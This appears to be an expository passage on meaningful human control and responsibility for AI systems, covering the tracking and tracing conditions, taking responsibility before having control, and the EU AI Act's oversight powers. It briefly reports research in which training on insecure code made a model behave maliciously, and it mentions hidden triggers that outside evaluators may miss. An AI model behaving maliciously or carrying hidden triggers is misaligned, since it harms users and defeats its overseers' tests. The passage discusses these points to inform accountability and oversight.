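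The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be a designer's or a legislator's rather than the user's. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that even after people have agreed on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not favor a single action. For example, a hiring system might compare two applicants whose strengths are so different that neither is the better choice. Two systems that made opposite choices could then both be responding well to the employer's reasons, so someone would still have to decide which system to use.

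People can also bring a system closer to tracking by changing where it operates. If a driverless car can't deal safely with cyclists, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving it a separate lane. The car's response table stays the same, but the conditions in its worst rows no longer arise.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he was sober and chose to drink.

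Tracing therefore includes a knowledge condition, but Kozlovski says the framework deliberately leaves open how much knowledge is required. A person might need only to know how the system typically behaves, or might need expert knowledge of its inner workings. Someone who knows the system's typical behavior knows part of the response table, while an expert might know why the table is as it is and so have a better idea of what to change.

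Knowledge alone, however extensive, isn't enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly what a weapon can't do but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect the commanders to decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the knowledge they need, and nobody intends any misuse, but no single person both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Nyholm allows the dimensions of control to be spread over several people. Tracing is stricter because it requires one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

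The requirement would help here, because a programmer who expected to answer for the weapon would have a reason to warn the commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing not only identifies someone to blame after an accident but also ensures that somebody is able and motivated to prevent one. The definition does seem to imply motivation, or at least makes it likely, but it doesn't imply ability, because a person can understand a system and expect to be blamed for it without being able to stop it.

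Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, fill this gap by requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. They imagine a car that can usually complete a whole trip by itself, and whose maker advertises this. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she has to stay alert and take over when the car alerts her with a message and a loud signal. The car doesn't check whether she is paying attention. She can always be blamed for failing to take over, but she may not have been able to do so. In 2018, a self-driving car operated by Uber, with a test driver on board, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski says that arbitrarily naming the driver, or a software engineer, as the responsible person would not achieve tracing.

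The tracing condition can be met when the tracking condition is not. Suppose a commander who fully understands a weapon and accepts responsibility for it launches it at a depot. An hour later she learns that the building is now a hospital, but the weapon can't receive new orders. Its conduct still traces to her, so she will have to answer for it. But it no longer tracks her reasons, because tracking would require it to turn back when those reasons changed, and it will strike anyway.

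A system can meet both conditions and still be unsafe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander could knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an illegal attack. The weapon does what she wants and she is to blame for the attack, so the weapon is under meaningful human control.

### Taking responsibility before having control

So far, responsibility has depended on whether someone already had control. Van de Poel and Sand argue that responsibility can come first when someone takes responsibility for the future. They imagine a woman worried about traffic in her neighborhood. She can't install speed bumps or lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for road safety. But if the city does nothing, she may take on the responsibility herself, and then organize her neighbors or run for the city council to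 get the power she needs.

In their view, her commitment is reasonable if she has good grounds to think that she can find a process that would make the roads safer, and that she can gain enough control to monitor it and step in when necessary. At the beginning, she needs only a realistic prospect of that control.

Accountability can lead to control by giving a developer reason to seek it. When Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code could make a model behave maliciously, developers had no established method for predicting or preventing such effects. A developer could still have taken responsibility for preventing them in her own models, and therefore paid for research, tested more widely and kept the power to withdraw a release. Taking responsibility would not by itself have made any model safer. If the research had failed, she would have been responsible for effects she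 could not control, and should probably have kept the model off the market.

The control she needs also requires less than complete knowledge of the response table. Van de Poel and Sand offer a comparison with the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for the passengers' safety. The director must hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles, have them inspected, and step in when these arrangements stop working. She has fulfilled her responsibility even if a storm then causes an accident she couldn't have prevented. She needs to know that her arrangements keep passengers safe in normal circumstances, but not what every driver would do in every situation.

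There are limits to how much responsibility people should take on. Van de Poel and Sand compare taking on responsibility to making a promise, which may be wrong if the person can't keep it or if it conflicts with duties they already have. Gaining control can also create new risks. A developer who built a tool to monitor every customer's conversations to prevent improper refunds would have more control over the model, but would also put the customers' privacy at risk.

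Assigning someone a task isn't enough to create this kind of moral responsibility. If a government made a developer responsible for everything that strangers did with copies of her model, van de Poel and Sand would call this a legal or political task, which becomes a moral responsibility only if she accepts it. She would have good reason to refuse, since she couldn't realistically control all the copies.

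### What a law adds

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, creates a forum of the kind Bovens describes. Developers of general-purpose models classed under the Act as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

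Such a law can make a developer run tests she would otherwise have skipped, and can let outsiders learn some of what she knows about the response table. It can also make news of a failure more likely to reach someone with the authority to act, which matters in a company where the tester and the executive are different people. These effects give the public more control over developers.

Lawmakers can't specify which training data will produce a safe model, because nobody can predict that reliably. An outside evaluator who only repeats the developer's tests will miss the same hidden triggers she did. Customers will still choose most of the conditions the model runs under. And a fine is imposed only after a failure has done harm, so it protects people only if the threat of it changed what the developer did beforehand, or if the first failure leads her to prevent the next.

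Under the Act, the Commission can also go beyond asking for explanations and require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal would work even if neither the developer nor the Commission understood why the model misbehaved, as long as the model ran only on computers the developer controlled. If the developer had already published the weights, the Commission could still fine the developer, but neither of them could get the copies back.
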